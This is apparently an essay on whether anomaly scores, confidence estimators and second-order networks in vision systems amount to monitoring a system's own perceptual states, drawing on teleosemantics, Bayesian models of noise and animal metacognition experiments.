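Noise in a brain's representations can affect behaviour without the brain representing that noise. *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) discusses brain-scanning methods that estimate how uncertain the visual cortex is about the tilt of a pattern. When this uncertainty is high, people's tilt judgements vary more. Some researchers conclude that people monitor their own uncertainty, but Peters and Azimi Asrari object that the result shows only that uncertainty affects decisions. A classifier also makes more mistakes with blurred pictures, whether or not any part of it measures the blur.

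They propose that the brain estimates its own noise in roughly the way Bayesian theories say it perceives the world. It combines a current estimate of the noise in a first-order representation with an expectation, learned from experience, of how noisy such representations usually are:

$$p(\text{noise} \mid \text{estimate}) \propto p(\text{estimate} \mid \text{noise})\; p(\text{noise})$$

On this proposal, a person's confidence rating reflects the combination, so it doesn't reveal either component by itself.

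The monitor with the outdated noise model relies entirely on its expected baseline of 0. If it could also measure the current baseline as 1, and weighted the two equally, its baseline estimate would be 0.5. An activity of 2 would then give a probability of 0.73, which is still too high but closer to the true 0.50.

The evidence that brains learn such expectations is indirect. Peters and Azimi Asrari trained a generative model on scans of people who were learning to move their own brain activity towards a target pattern. They weren't told the target and saw only how close they were getting. The noise distributions the model learned captured some of the differences in how well people did the task. This fits the idea that people learn about their own noise, but a model could capture those differences even if the brain stores no such distribution.

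### Is the cause a separate quantity?

The case for a separate estimate of the cause is strongest on Michel's version of the theory, in which the discriminator classifies states by their origin. Peters and Azimi Asrari distinguish perceptual reality monitoring from higher-order state space theory in the same terms. Higher-order state space theory needs only one dimension, signal strength, while perceptual reality monitoring has a second that runs from reality to imagination.

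If strength alone is enough, the second dimension is unnecessary. The simulations in the preprint on sensory precision support this simpler view. In the worked example, too, the monitor calculated the probability of a stimulus using only strength and a noise model. But that worked only because the internal activity was weak. If vivid imagery produced activity with the same distribution as a real stimulus, the probability would stay at its prior value at every strength, and a monitor would need another cue to tell the two apart.

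Another objection is that a signal may be both internal and external. Dijkstra and Fleming found that imagined and perceived signals mix, so the same activity could come partly from a faint stimulus and partly from imagery. A monitor might then need to estimate both whether a stimulus is present and how much of the activity would remain without it.

Nor does a present cause make a state reliable. The dog that produced the features of a cat was really in front of the camera. One can combine the two questions by multiplying two probabilities:

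$$P(\text{reliable}) = P(\text{present cause}) \times P(\text{accurate} \mid \text{present cause})$$

Ordinary uncertainty estimates concern the second factor. When a well-calibrated classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.94, it estimates how often that label is right for pictures like those in its training data, all of which came from a working camera. If there is an even chance that the frame is left over from earlier, the state's reliability is 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.47. For the silhouette at dusk, the first factor is close to 1, and the second is 0.5 for "dog" but close to 1 for "animal".

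## Does a second network trained on the first one's hidden states come closer?

A second-order network is trained on a first network's hidden states to judge that network's performance. It comes somewhat closer to a reality monitor than fixed scores such as softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis distance, because it can learn from examples of the first network's right and wrong answers, while those scores use formulas that relate to errors only indirectly. However, it may learn only what the first network's output already shows, and its usual training doesn't teach it to recognise activity that has no present cause.

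### Networks that bet on their own answers

Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, distinguish knowledge in a network from knowledge for the network. They cite a network by Geoffrey Hinton that learned to complete family relationships and developed hidden features for nationality, although nothing in its input marked nationality. The network could use those features only to name relatives. Cleeremans and colleagues suggest that a second network could take such features as input and use them for something else.

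In the first simulation, a small network with 5 hidden units learned to name ten digits. A second network received the hidden values and learned to reproduce the activity of all 35 units in the first. After 50 to 100 rounds of training, the second network's error had fallen by a larger proportion than the first's. The hidden values therefore contained usable information before the first network could name the digits well, though the second network had only ten patterns to learn. In another simulation, the second network classified the hidden patterns as right or wrong by placing a high or low wager.

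In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) used wagering networks to model three experiments in which people bet on their own decisions. One involved GY, a patient with blindsight, who located faint stimuli in his blind field better than chance but bet badly on his answers.

In the blindsight simulation, the first network learned to reproduce an input pattern that marked a stimulus's position. A comparator calculated the difference between each input and the matching output. Two wagering units learned to use those differences to bet advantageously, which meant betting high when the first network was right and low when it was wrong. The researchers then added noise to the input to imitate faint stimuli. The 15 networks still got 78.5% of answers right, compared with 80% for clean input, but the share of advantageous wagers fell from 66% to 48.5%. Pasquali and colleagues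 consider this a close match to GY's performance.

The match is weaker if we look separately at right and wrong answers. The published totals give these rates:

| | Right answers with a high wager | Wrong answers with a high wager |
|---|---|---|
| GY, faint stimuli | 16% | 23% |
| Networks, noisy input | 37% | 9% |
| GY, clear stimuli | 80% | 20% |
| Networks, clean input | 63% | 23% |

Unlike GY's bets on faint stimuli, the networks' bets on noisy input clearly favoured their right answers. Treating the two rates as hits and false alarms gives a separation of 0.99 for noisy input and 1.09 for clean input. The noise mainly made the networks more reluctant to bet, so the simulation doesn't reproduce GY's lack of insight. The share of advantageous wagers doesn't show this because it depends on how willing the networks are to bet. If they had always bet high, 80% of their wagers on clean input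 would have been advantageous.

The second simulation tested whether wagering carries over to new material. The wagering units first learned to bet on random patterns, half of which the first network had learned to reproduce. The researchers then froze the wagering units, reset the first network and trained it on letter strings from an artificial grammar. After short training, the first network classified 72% of strings correctly, and the wagering units bet high on 51% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Because the wagering units had never been trained on letter strings, they had apparently learned a general sign of error.

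Only the third simulation, a card-gambling task, used a second network that received the first one's hidden values. The second network learned to bet high when the chosen card brought a reward. When this network had a low learning rate, good betting lagged behind good card choices, as it did in people. Pasquali and colleagues think this design resembles awareness less than the comparator does, because the second network's knowledge remains tied to the first network's task and doesn't represent accuracy itself. They add that none of their networks is conscious.

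### Predicting the probability of the true class

ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies a similar idea to image classifiers. Engineers freeze a trained classifier and attach a small network to its hidden features. The small network outputs a confidence *ĉ*(*x*), and its training target is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label *y*:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat c(x_i) - p(y_i \mid x_i)\right)^2$$

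When the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.936, "cat" 0.047 and "horse" 0.017, its softmax confidence is 0.936 whatever the picture shows. The true-class probability is 0.936 if the picture shows a dog, but only 0.047 if it shows a cat. A true-class probability above ½ guarantees that the classifier's label is right, because no other class can have a higher probability. With *K* classes, a true-class probability below 1/*K* guarantees that the label is wrong, because some other class must be above 1/*K*.

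Nobody knows the correct label when the system is in use, so ConfidNet has to estimate the target from the features. Let *P*(*k* | *h*) be how often class *k* is really the correct one for inputs with hidden features *h*. The estimate that minimises the squared error is

$$\hat c = \sum_k P(k \mid h)\, p(k \mid x)$$

If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, *P* equals *p* and the best estimate is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.879 in the example. That can be calculated from the softmax output without a second network. But if half the pictures with these features are dogs and half are cats, the best estimate is 0.49, and the second network has found an error that the softmax output doesn't show. ConfidNet therefore helps most where the classifier's probabilities are wrong in a way that can be predicted from its features.

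The second network also needs examples of the first network's mistakes to learn from, but a classifier may make very few on its training pictures, as was the case for the one Guérin and colleagues examined.

Researchers train similar readouts, often simple linear ones called probes, on the hidden states of language models. *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* (Cacioli, 2026) lists learned linear readouts among several kinds of confidence measure that fail persistently in language models. It also reports that some frontier models' confidence signals were uninformative about their errors or misleading.

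### Removing an agent's self-model

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, 2025) tested whether confidence depends on a separate monitoring component by removing that component from trained agents. Each agent moved through a small grid, saw one of two noisy cues, and went to one of two places to indicate which it had seen. On half the trials, it also gave a confidence between 0 and 1. A value above 0.5 counted as a bet, which gained or lost a point.

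The agent stored information about the cue in a four-slot workspace. Its self-model received the contents of the workspace, the agent's other memory, the agent's intended action and two measures of uncertainty, but did not receive the grid directly. It compressed these inputs, 89 numbers in total, into a summary. The component that produced the confidence used only this summary and was trained on examples of whether the agent's decision was right. The component that chose actions used the workspace directly, without going through the self-model.

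Phua trained 20 agents from different random starting points and tested each with its self-model intact and with the summary replaced by zeros. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 88.5% with the self-model and 88.2% without, but the type-2 AUROC of the agents' confidence fell from 0.92 to exactly 0.50. Replacing the summary with noise had the same effect. Emptying the workspace while leaving the self-model in place also reduced the AUROC to about chance, so the self-model depended on the state it was monitoring.

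The result, which Phua compares to blindsight, largely follows from how the agent was built. The self-model had no effect on actions and was the only thing that confidence depended on. Without the summary, confidence stayed at about 0.54 on every trial, so it couldn't rank answers. The experiment shows that the self-model contained information about errors, but not that an agent needs a self-model to have such information. The probabilities of the intended actions were still available after the summary was removed, and Phua doesn't report how well they would have predicted errors. The summary predicted errors better than a standard compression of the same inputs, by about 5 percentage points of AUROC.

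Phua is cautious about the wider significance because the tasks were simple, the agents learned by imitating a perfect player, and explicit labels taught them when to be confident, so it is unclear whether the ability would develop from rewards alone. In another of Phua's experiments, agents with a self-model tolerated far more noise in the workspace than agents without one. But they remained robust when the self-model was switched off, so the monitor may contribute less to this robustness than the comparison suggests.

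### Learning a detector's error rates

MetaGen learns about a vision system without any access to its hidden states. Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Learning a metacognition for object perception*, designed it for an object detector that lists the objects it finds in several views of one scene. For each category *c*, MetaGen estimates a miss rate *M<sub>c</sub>* and a false-alarm rate *FA<sub>c</sub>*:

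$$P(\text{detector reports } c) = \begin{cases} 1 - M_c & \text{if } c \text{ is present} \\ FA_c & \text{if } c \text{ is absent} \end{cases}$$

MetaGen infers the detector's error rates and the contents of the scenes together, without labels showing which reports are right. To do this, it assumes that objects don't appear or vanish between views. If the detector reports a cone in all three views of a scene but a sphere in only one, the sphere was probably a false alarm, and MetaGen raises its estimate of how often the detector reports spheres that aren't there.

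The learned rates can overrule a majority. Suppose the detector reports a sphere in three views out of five, misses real spheres 10% of the time and invents them 40% of the time. If spheres are present in half of all scenes, the probability that one is present is

$$\frac{0.9^3 \times 0.1^2}{0.9^3 \times 0.1^2 + 0.4^3 \times 0.6^2} = 0.24$$

Two reports out of five can be convincing evidence that a category is present if the detector often misses that category but rarely reports it falsely. With a miss rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probability that it is present is 0.94.

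Berke and colleagues tested MetaGen on 35,000 simulated vision systems, each viewing 75 scenes. After learning a system's error rates, MetaGen correctly inferred the contents of 85.6% of scenes. Majority voting, which accepts any object reported in more than half the views, scored 80.3%, and a version of MetaGen that kept its initial estimates of the error rates scored 80.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about the particular vision system. At a fairly high noise level, the gap between MetaGen and majority voting was much wider, with scores of 58.9% and 19.2%.

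The simulated systems made the kind of errors that MetaGen assumes, but a real detector may repeat an error in every view. If it mistakes a shadow for a dog from all five angles, MetaGen will count the agreement between views as evidence that the dog is there. Berke and colleagues mention demonstrations on a real detector, but their measurements come only from simulations.

### More access without more information

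MetaGen finds errors using only a detector's outputs, while a measure that draws on a whole network can find fewer than softmax does. Cacioli studied predictive coding networks, in which each layer also predicts the activity of the layer below it. The network's "energy" adds up the squared errors of these predictions and a cross-entropy term for the output. (It is a different quantity from the energy score.)

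For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Cacioli's probe fixes the output to that class, lets the hidden states settle and records the energy. The class with the lowest energy is the answer, and the gap to the second-lowest is the confidence. Every layer contributes to this number, so it seems to contain more than softmax confidence does. But Cacioli argues that the energy for class *k* is approximately

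$$E_k(x) \approx -\log p(k \mid x) + R_k(x) + C(x)$$

where *p*(*k* | *x*) is the ordinary softmax probability. *C* is the same for every class, so it cancels when one energy is subtracted from another. With classes 1 and 2 having the lowest and second-lowest energies, the confidence is

$$E_2 - E_1 \approx \log \frac{p(1 \mid x)}{p(2 \mid x)} + R_2(x) - R_1(x)$$

The argument depends on the hidden states barely moving while they settle, and in Cacioli's measurements the energy fell by only 0.08%. The energy for a class then mostly reflects how far the last hidden layer is from the activity the network predicts for that class. Training brings the two together for the correct class, so the mismatch contains roughly the same information as the softmax. The rest of the energy, *R*, comes from lower layers, and training doesn't push it to track correctness. Cacioli concedes that the argument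 relies heavily on the assumed match between hidden activity and prediction, and that it doesn't prove the probe can never beat softmax.

The probe did worse than softmax in every condition of the first study, which used one training run per condition and 1,280 test pictures. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (Cacioli, 2026) repeated the main test with ten runs and added two kinds of network trained without cross-entropy. The figures are type-2 AUROCs.

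| Network | Softmax | Energy probe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, cross-entropy | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| Standard, squared error | 0.836 | 0.799 |
| Bidirectional, squared error | 0.824 | 0.832 |

The probe's small lead in the last row appeared in all ten runs, so the first result doesn't hold for every predictive coding network. But this lead isn't good evidence that richer internal activity helps. The bidirectional network's hidden states moved only about 1.6 times as much as the standard network's, far short of the tenfold difference Cacioli had set in advance as the criterion. Top-down predictions also made up less than 1% of the bidirectional network's energy.

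Cacioli also divided the logits of the cross-entropy networks by about 15, which lowered the softmax AUROC from 0.841 to 0.789 and removed two-thirds of the gap. This suggests the size of the logits accounts for much of softmax's advantage. The rescaling doesn't make the probe more useful, because an engineer could leave the logits as they are.

### Does the second network predict errors that the output does not?

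Comparing AUROCs can't fully answer this question. In Cacioli's experiments, each measure was tested on how well it predicted errors in its own answers. On standard networks, the probe's answers were right 69% of the time and the softmax's 79%, so the two were tested on different sets of errors. Even when two measures are tested on the same errors, the one with the lower AUROC may catch some that the other misses.

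A better test holds the first network's output fixed. Suppose a classifier labels 200 pictures, each with a softmax confidence of 0.9, and 180 of the labels are right. A second network then divides the pictures into two groups of 100. If 98 labels are right in one group and 82 in the other, the second network has found something that softmax confidence doesn't show. It has added nothing for these pictures if each group has 90 right labels.

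The full version of the test uses all the logits, because a second network might only be making better use of the output than the maximum softmax probability does. Let *s* be the second network's score and *f* the list of logits. The score adds information if

$$I(\text{correct};\, s \mid f) > 0$$

Engineers can train one model to predict errors from the logits and another to predict them from the logits and *s*, then compare the two on new pictures. Both models need the same training examples of right and wrong labels. Otherwise the second network might do better only because it was trained on the classifier's mistakes and the fixed score was not.

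Hidden features can contain this extra information. With 256 features and ten classes, the logits depend on at most ten directions in feature space, and a picture may be unusual in any of the others. Li and colleagues found that adding the Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence helped on ImageNet, which suggests that such differences may sometimes matter. MetaGen finds errors that a single output doesn't show, but its extra information comes from other views and the assumption that objects persist.

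A second network could pass this test and still not be a reality monitor. It might have learned that labels are often wrong for pictures taken at dusk, which would improve its predictions without helping it tell a present animal from a remembered one.

### Which requirements does a second network meet?

The first requirement, several sources of internal activity, depends on the first network, so adding a second one doesn't help. Phua's agents come closest to meeting it, because their workspace can hold a cue after it disappears.

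The second requirement is that the judgement be directed at internal states. A network that takes hidden features as input does as well on this requirement as the Mahalanobis detector, but no better. But if engineers gave ConfidNet its own copy of the classifier's layers and trained that copy further, its score would no longer respond to disturbances in the classifier's features. MetaGen models the detector's general tendencies and has no access to the state behind a particular report.

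A second network makes little progress on the fourth requirement, an output that refers to the state judged. A wager or a confidence value is a single number, much like an anomaly score, and it is a further question whether such a number can be about a perceptual state. MetaGen's output is more specific, since it can reject the sphere and keep the cone.

MetaGen also comes closest to meeting the fifth requirement, a strong influence on belief and action, because its inferences replace the detector's list of objects. In the blindsight simulation, the wager didn't change the first network's answer, and in Phua's experiment, the confidence didn't affect where the agent went. An engineer could use ConfidNet's output to decide whether to accept an answer, but could do the same with softmax confidence.

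These systems improve mainly on the third requirement, sensitivity to reliability, because they learn about errors as well as typical inputs. But these errors aren't failures to reflect the present. Phua's agents had to report a cue that was no longer visible, so high confidence was appropriate for a state that a reality monitor should classify as memory. ConfidNet would score the features left over from the car's last clear frame the same as when that frame was new. If the camera froze and kept sending that frame, MetaGen would find the same objects in every view and become more confident that they were there.

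## Does an anomaly score represent the perceptual state, and is using it monitoring?

An anomaly score computed from a classifier's hidden features depends on those features, but that doesn't make it a representation of them. A reality monitor has to judge the system's own states, so whether the score can serve as one depends partly on what makes one state represent another. On the most promising theories, what a signal represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. If a score controls whether the system outputs its label, these theories give a fair reason to say that it represents the label, and a weaker reason to say that it represents the perceptual state behind the label.

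### Why correlation is not enough

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever it correlates with best. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, examine a version by the psychologist Marius Usher. An internal state *R<sub>i</sub>* represents *S<sub>i</sub>* if, for every alternative *j*,

$$P(R_i \mid S_i) > P(R_i \mid S_j) \quad\text{and}\quad P(S_i \mid R_i) > P(S_i \mid R_j)$$

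In words, *S<sub>i</sub>* is the thing most likely to produce *R<sub>i</sub>*, and *S<sub>i</sub>* is more probable given *R<sub>i</sub>* than given any other internal state.

This theory has trouble with causal chains. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, describe someone watching a red object move. The visual system represents the motion in one pathway and the colour in another, then combines them. The combined state correlates with the motion state at least as well as with the object, because the motion state helps produce the combined state. If most moving things are red, both conditions can hold for the motion state, and the theory then counts an ordinary perception of a red moving object as a metarepresentation.

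A classifier has the same problem. Suppose a network produces dog-like features for 90% of dog pictures, and labels a picture "dog" whenever it produces those features. The probability of the label is 0.9 given a dog but 1 given dog-like features, so the label would represent the features rather than the dog. By the same reasoning, each layer of a network could represent the layer before it. An anomaly score would then be a metarepresentation, but so would nearly everything else in the network, and the second requirement would no longer distinguish monitors from the rest of the network.

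The theory can also make the opposite mistake and classify a genuine metarepresentation as first-order. Suppose a creature has a metarepresentation of seeing red, and some other stimulus can trigger it directly. In surroundings where this stimulus usually accompanies red things, the metarepresentation may correlate better with red things than with the perceptual state, so the theory would classify it as first-order. Sebastián and Artiga point out that if a higher-order theory of consciousness is also true, creatures in those surroundings would have no experiences of red, and they find this extremely implausible.

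Chris Eliasmith, who defends a theory of this kind, adds the condition that a state can't represent anything that the system's own computations link it to. This condition stops the label from representing the features. But Sebastián and Artiga object that it also rules out, by definition, any metarepresentation that a system computes from its target. An anomaly score could then never represent the features it is computed from, however the system used it.

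In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián list several faults of theories that rely on information alone. One is that these theories pick out the wrong link in a causal chain. The usual remedy is to add a function, meaning what a state is supposed to do. Peters and Azimi Asrari also assume that a representation is more than a statistical correlation.

### Content from use

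Teleosemantics, a family of theories associated with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, explains representation by function. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) applies a version of it to the brain, in which a sender produces a signal and a receiver acts on it. The receiver's job is to bring about some effect, but its success depends on a condition it can't observe directly. If the receiver does better by relying on the signal than by ignoring it, the relation between the signal and that condition explains the improvement, and the signal represents the condition. The signal also has directive content, which is the effect it is supposed to help bring about.

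Senders and receivers can get their functions from natural selection, learning or explicit design, so this account does not exclude engineered detectors. The philosopher Nicholas Shea's later definition of a function, which Egan quotes, also covers outputs that someone intentionally designed a system to produce.

Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that even a simple brain signal can be a metarepresentation. His test is whether the signal's correctness depends on what another representation represents. It isn't enough for the signal to concern that representation in some other way. A 2014 blog post about the paper, with the same title, gives the example of a price tag. Someone who remarks that the price is lower than last week is metarepresenting, because the remark is about what the tag represents, whereas a remark that the tag came from a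 dot-matrix printer is about the tag but not the price.

Shea's signal comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. They fire more when an animal gets a reward it didn't expect, and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. In a simplified model, the brain stores an expected reward *V* for each action. When the action brings a reward *r*, the neurons signal the difference δ, and the brain uses it to revise *V*:

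$$\delta = r - V, \qquad V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here α sets the speed of learning. If the brain expects a reward of 5 and receives 8, then δ is 3, and with α = 0.1 the new expectation is 5.3. Shea holds that δ has two contents. It indicates that the expected reward differs from the feedback by 3, and it directs the brain to raise the expectation in proportion.

Suppose an action yields an average reward of 8, but the brain, early in learning, still expects 5. When a reward of 8 arrives, δ causes a revision that helps because the expectation was 3 too low, which is a fact about what a representation represents. If δ's content mentioned only the world, such as "this reward was 3 above the average for this action", it would be false here, because the reward was exactly average.

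Pain and Mann extend the argument to predictive processing, the theory that each level of a hierarchy in the brain predicts the activity of the level below and receives an error signal in return. They argue that the error signal represents how wrong a prediction was, because this explains why revising the model in response improves its predictions. They leave open whether the brain really contains such hierarchies. Some philosophers reject even Shea's simpler case, arguing that error signals are evaluations a system uses to adjust itself, not representations.

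### Does the argument extend to an anomaly score?

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the current features are from those of the training pictures. This makes it a little like a prediction error, but it compares a pattern of activity with an average pattern, whereas δ compares an expected reward with the reward received. Nothing in the distance's calculation depends on whether the features are true of the scene. A large distance may be good evidence that something has interfered with the features, but it isn't yet a judgement about whether they are true.

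The score can also gain content from how it is used. Suppose engineers build a gate that withholds the label when the distance is too large, and set the threshold to reduce wrong answers. The gate has no direct access to whether a label is wrong, so if the score improves its performance, that is because large distances tend to go with wrong labels. On the teleosemantic account, a large distance then means roughly "this label is probably wrong". Whether a label is wrong depends on what the label represents, so the score passes Shea's test.

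If engineers instead use the same score to choose unfamiliar pictures for the next round of training, they succeed because the score is related to how unfamiliar a picture is. The score then represents something about the picture, so it is first-order.

As with the reward signal, one could propose that the score represents only something in the world. Many classifiers do badly in fog, so perhaps the gate works because a large distance indicates fog. We can test this against the view that the score represents the perceptual state by supposing that engineers install a new classifier that handles fog well. A fog sensor connected to the gate would keep withholding labels that are now right. A Mahalanobis score computed from the new classifier's features could still help the gate withhold unreliable labels, though the engineers would have to refit it and reset the threshold.

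In Shea's case, however, the brain uses δ to revise the expectation that δ is about, whereas the gate acts only on the label and leaves the hidden features unchanged. So the use that gives the score its content connects it more directly to the label than to the perceptual state.

### What would make the score false?

Representations can be false, so one way to find out what a score represents is to ask when it would be false. If it means "this input is atypical", it is false when such pictures are common in the training data. If it means "this label is probably wrong", it is false when most labels with similar scores are right. A single right label doesn't refute it, because the claim is about a probability. If it means "this state is unreliable", it is false when the state is a good guide to the world now, no matter how odd the picture is or what label it gets.

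Suppose a detector flags each of the following cases:

| Flagged case | "This input is atypical" | "This label is probably wrong" | "This state is unreliable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pencil sketch of a dog, given to a classifier that labels most sketches correctly | True | False | False |
| An ordinary photograph of three objects, all well represented, where the dataset accepts only one as the label and the classifier has to guess which | False | True | False |
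| An empty road left over from a camera's last clear frame, on a route that is nearly always empty | False | False | True |

Each flag is correct on only one reading. Shea holds that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure, so it helps to ask which flags engineers would treat as failures. On an OOD benchmark, the flag on the sketch counts as a success and the flag on the photograph of three objects counts as a failure. On a failure-prediction benchmark, the reverse is true if the sketch gets the right label and the photograph the wrong one. The flag on the leftover road would count as a failure on both. If a score gets its content from what engineers selected it to do, a detector selected by these benchmarks doesn't represent states as unreliable.

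An engineer might reply that the aim was always to protect the car from unreliable perception, and that the benchmarks were only a means to that end. Whether this reply helps depends on a dispute within teleosemantics. Millikan discusses Shea's proposal to add an "input condition", which requires a simple representation to carry correlational information. A score computed from the leftover features carries no information about whether the frame is current, so under Shea's condition the engineer's intention couldn't make the score represent that. The score might still carry information about other kinds of unreliability, such as distorted features.

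Perhaps there is no single right answer. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, is a pluralist about what determines content. Egan goes further in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, treating the vehicles of representation (the physical states themselves) as real but the content we assign to them as a pragmatic matter. On such a view, two researchers with different purposes might describe the same score differently without either being mistaken. That would suit engineers, but it is awkward for perceptual reality monitoring theory, because whether someone consciously sees a red dot shouldn't depend on what a researcher wants to explain. A defender of the theory who accepted Egan's view would therefore have to define the monitor by what it does.

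### Animals that decline to answer

Researchers have had a similar argument about animals for about thirty years. In 1995, J. David Smith and colleagues reported an experiment with a dolphin that had learned to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for lower tones. The dolphin could press a third paddle to skip to an easier trial, and did so mainly for tones close to 2,100 hertz, where it often made mistakes. One interpretation is that the dolphin knew when it was uncertain.

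The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that first-order beliefs and desires are enough to explain such behaviour. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the dolphin, a wrong one −1 and the escape paddle 0.2. If *p* is how strongly the dolphin believes that the tone is the high one, pressing "high" has an expected value of

$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

Pressing "low" has an expected value of 1 − 2*p*, so the dolphin should escape whenever *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. This requires only a belief about the tone, not one about the dolphin's own mind. To explain why animals hesitate, Carruthers adds a "gatekeeping" mechanism that holds back action when rival options are nearly equal in strength. Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, rejects the idea that metacognition is just this mechanism.

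Carruthers's argument applies directly to softmax confidence. If a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.55 and a gate withholds the label, we can read the 0.55 as weak evidence about the animal in the picture. An argument against this first-order reading is that a gate receiving only the number, without the label, treats 0.55 the same way for a dog, a horse or a ship. The objects differ, but in each case the classifier's best label has about the same chance of being right, at least if its probabilities are accurate. A defender of the first-order reading could answer that the pictures are all hard to classify, which is partly a fact about the pictures.

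The philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019) questions whether metacognition has to involve metarepresentation. She suggests that reflecting on what one knows requires concepts of knowledge and of mental states, which many animals probably lack, though the prefix "meta" makes it tempting to read metacognition this way. In what she calls procedural metacognition, an animal evaluates its own cognitive activity through feelings such as confidence, which guide its behaviour without the animal representing its mental states as such. According to Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, such feelings are both descriptive and directive, like the signals in teleosemantics.

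An anomaly score that guides a decision might count as a very simple form of procedural metacognition, if a system without feelings can have procedural metacognition. Proust and Shea would disagree about whether this rules out metarepresentation, partly because they use the word "metarepresentation" differently. Proust reserves it for representations of the meaning of a proposition. Shea requires only a correctness condition of the right kind, so a signal in a creature with no concepts can qualify.

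Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment bears on whether animals respond to their own states. Monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, could either take a memory test or decline it for a less attractive reward. They did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they couldn't avoid, and they declined more often when Hampton hadn't shown them a picture at the start. No picture was visible when they chose, so the choice probably depended on the state of their memory. A Mahalanobis score would pass a similar test, since noise in the hidden features changes it even when the picture stays the same. But Carruthers could reply that a weak memory simply makes a monkey less inclined to take the test, without anything in the monkey representing the memory as weak.

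In *Comparative Metacognition* (2019) and later work, Carruthers and Williams doubt that animals have even simple forms of model-based metacognition, which relies on a model of one's own mind, but they defend two kinds of model-free metacognition. One occurs in curiosity and failed memory searches, and involves representations with the content "unknown". The other guides decisions about mental effort, and relies on a signal of how much the brain's executive resources are engaged.

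An anomaly flag is somewhat like "unknown", but curiosity usually leads an animal to find out more, while a typical detector only rejects the input. The effort signal is more like the gauge of a vision system's memory use. It would fail Shea's test because its correctness doesn't depend on what any other state represents.

### One score for two animals

Suppose a photograph shows a clear dog with a blurred cat behind it. The network represents both animals, but the dog much better. A detector that scores whole pictures produces one score, which isn't specific to either animal. The system can therefore reject the poor representation of the cat only by also rejecting the good representation of the dog.

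A later component cannot identify from the score which animal is anomalous. Many classifiers average their features over the regions of a picture before the final layer. For example, a single feature, measured in standard deviations of this average, might have the expected value in the dog's region but be off by 6 in the cat's region, which is the same size. The average is then off by 3, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is 9. It would also be 9 if the dog were blurred instead of the cat, or if both regions were off by 3.

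The score can still have content despite this attachment problem. It could mean "something in this picture is badly represented", which would pass Shea's test. But unlike the pointer in Michel's account, it wouldn't identify which state to distrust.

A single number can, however, still be about one particular state. The reward signal is a number that doesn't itself identify an expectation, but it is about the expectation for the action just taken because the brain then revises that expectation. Similarly, many object-detection systems draw a box around each object and give each box its own confidence score, perhaps 0.98 for a dog and 0.55 for a cat. The box's position shows which object its score is about, so the system needs no separate pointer.

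A score for a single box can have the same problem. Under an orange street lamp, a network might represent a dog's shape accurately and its colour badly. One score for the box doesn't distinguish the accurate shape from the inaccurate colour, although a system that only needs to avoid the dog could safely rely on the shape.

### Logging, refusing and reweighting

In *Metamemory*, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens (1990) gave the standard account of monitoring. They divide cognition into an object level, which does the ordinary work, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, where it updates the model. Control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues, changes or stops activity at the object level. For example, a student who judges that a word is now familiar stops studying it.

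A car that only writes its anomaly scores to a disk is keeping records rather than monitoring. Information leaves the object level, but nothing in the car uses it to update a model or control perception. If engineers read the log a month later and retrain the network, monitoring occurs only in the larger system that includes them.

Refusing to classify is a much better candidate. The gate receives information from the classifier's activity and stops the classifier from answering, and Nelson and Narens count stopping a process as a form of control. If engineers have set the threshold to reduce wrong labels, the score also plausibly has higher-order content. Michel's discriminator also works mainly as a gate. The gate's model of the classifier is little more than a threshold. But people also answer "I don't know" at once when asked for a stranger's telephone number, and it isn't obvious that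 they consult a rich model of their memory first.

A system can easily refuse to answer without monitoring itself. A fog sensor on the roof could operate the same gate, often at the right moments. A classifier can also treat "no answer" as one more option with its own expected value, and choose it the way Carruthers's dolphin chooses the escape paddle. Refusal amounts to monitoring only if the anomaly score comes from the classifier's own states and the gate uses the score to track the classifier's errors.

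When both conditions hold, the gate seems to be a monitor in a modest sense, but it monitors the classifier's answer. Suppose another program uses the same hidden features to track the dog from one frame to the next. The gate may withhold the label "dog" while the tracking program relies on the features as before. A monitor of the perceptual state would have to affect everything that depends on that state, or at least the parts of the system that form beliefs.

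Reweighting comes closer to this. Suppose a camera puts an obstacle at 20 metres and a radar puts it at 26, and the software combines the two estimates according to their error variances:

$$d = \frac{d_{\text{cam}}/\sigma^2_{\text{cam}} + d_{\text{radar}}/\sigma^2_{\text{radar}}}{1/\sigma^2_{\text{cam}} + 1/\sigma^2_{\text{radar}}}$$

If both variances are 4, the combined distance is 23 metres. If a high anomaly score then leads the software to raise the camera's variance to 12, the combined distance becomes 24.5 metres. The score applies specifically to the camera's estimate and changes how much that estimate influences the system's representation of the road. The variance is also a small model of how noisy the camera's estimates are, which fits Nelson and Narens's account better than a threshold alone does.

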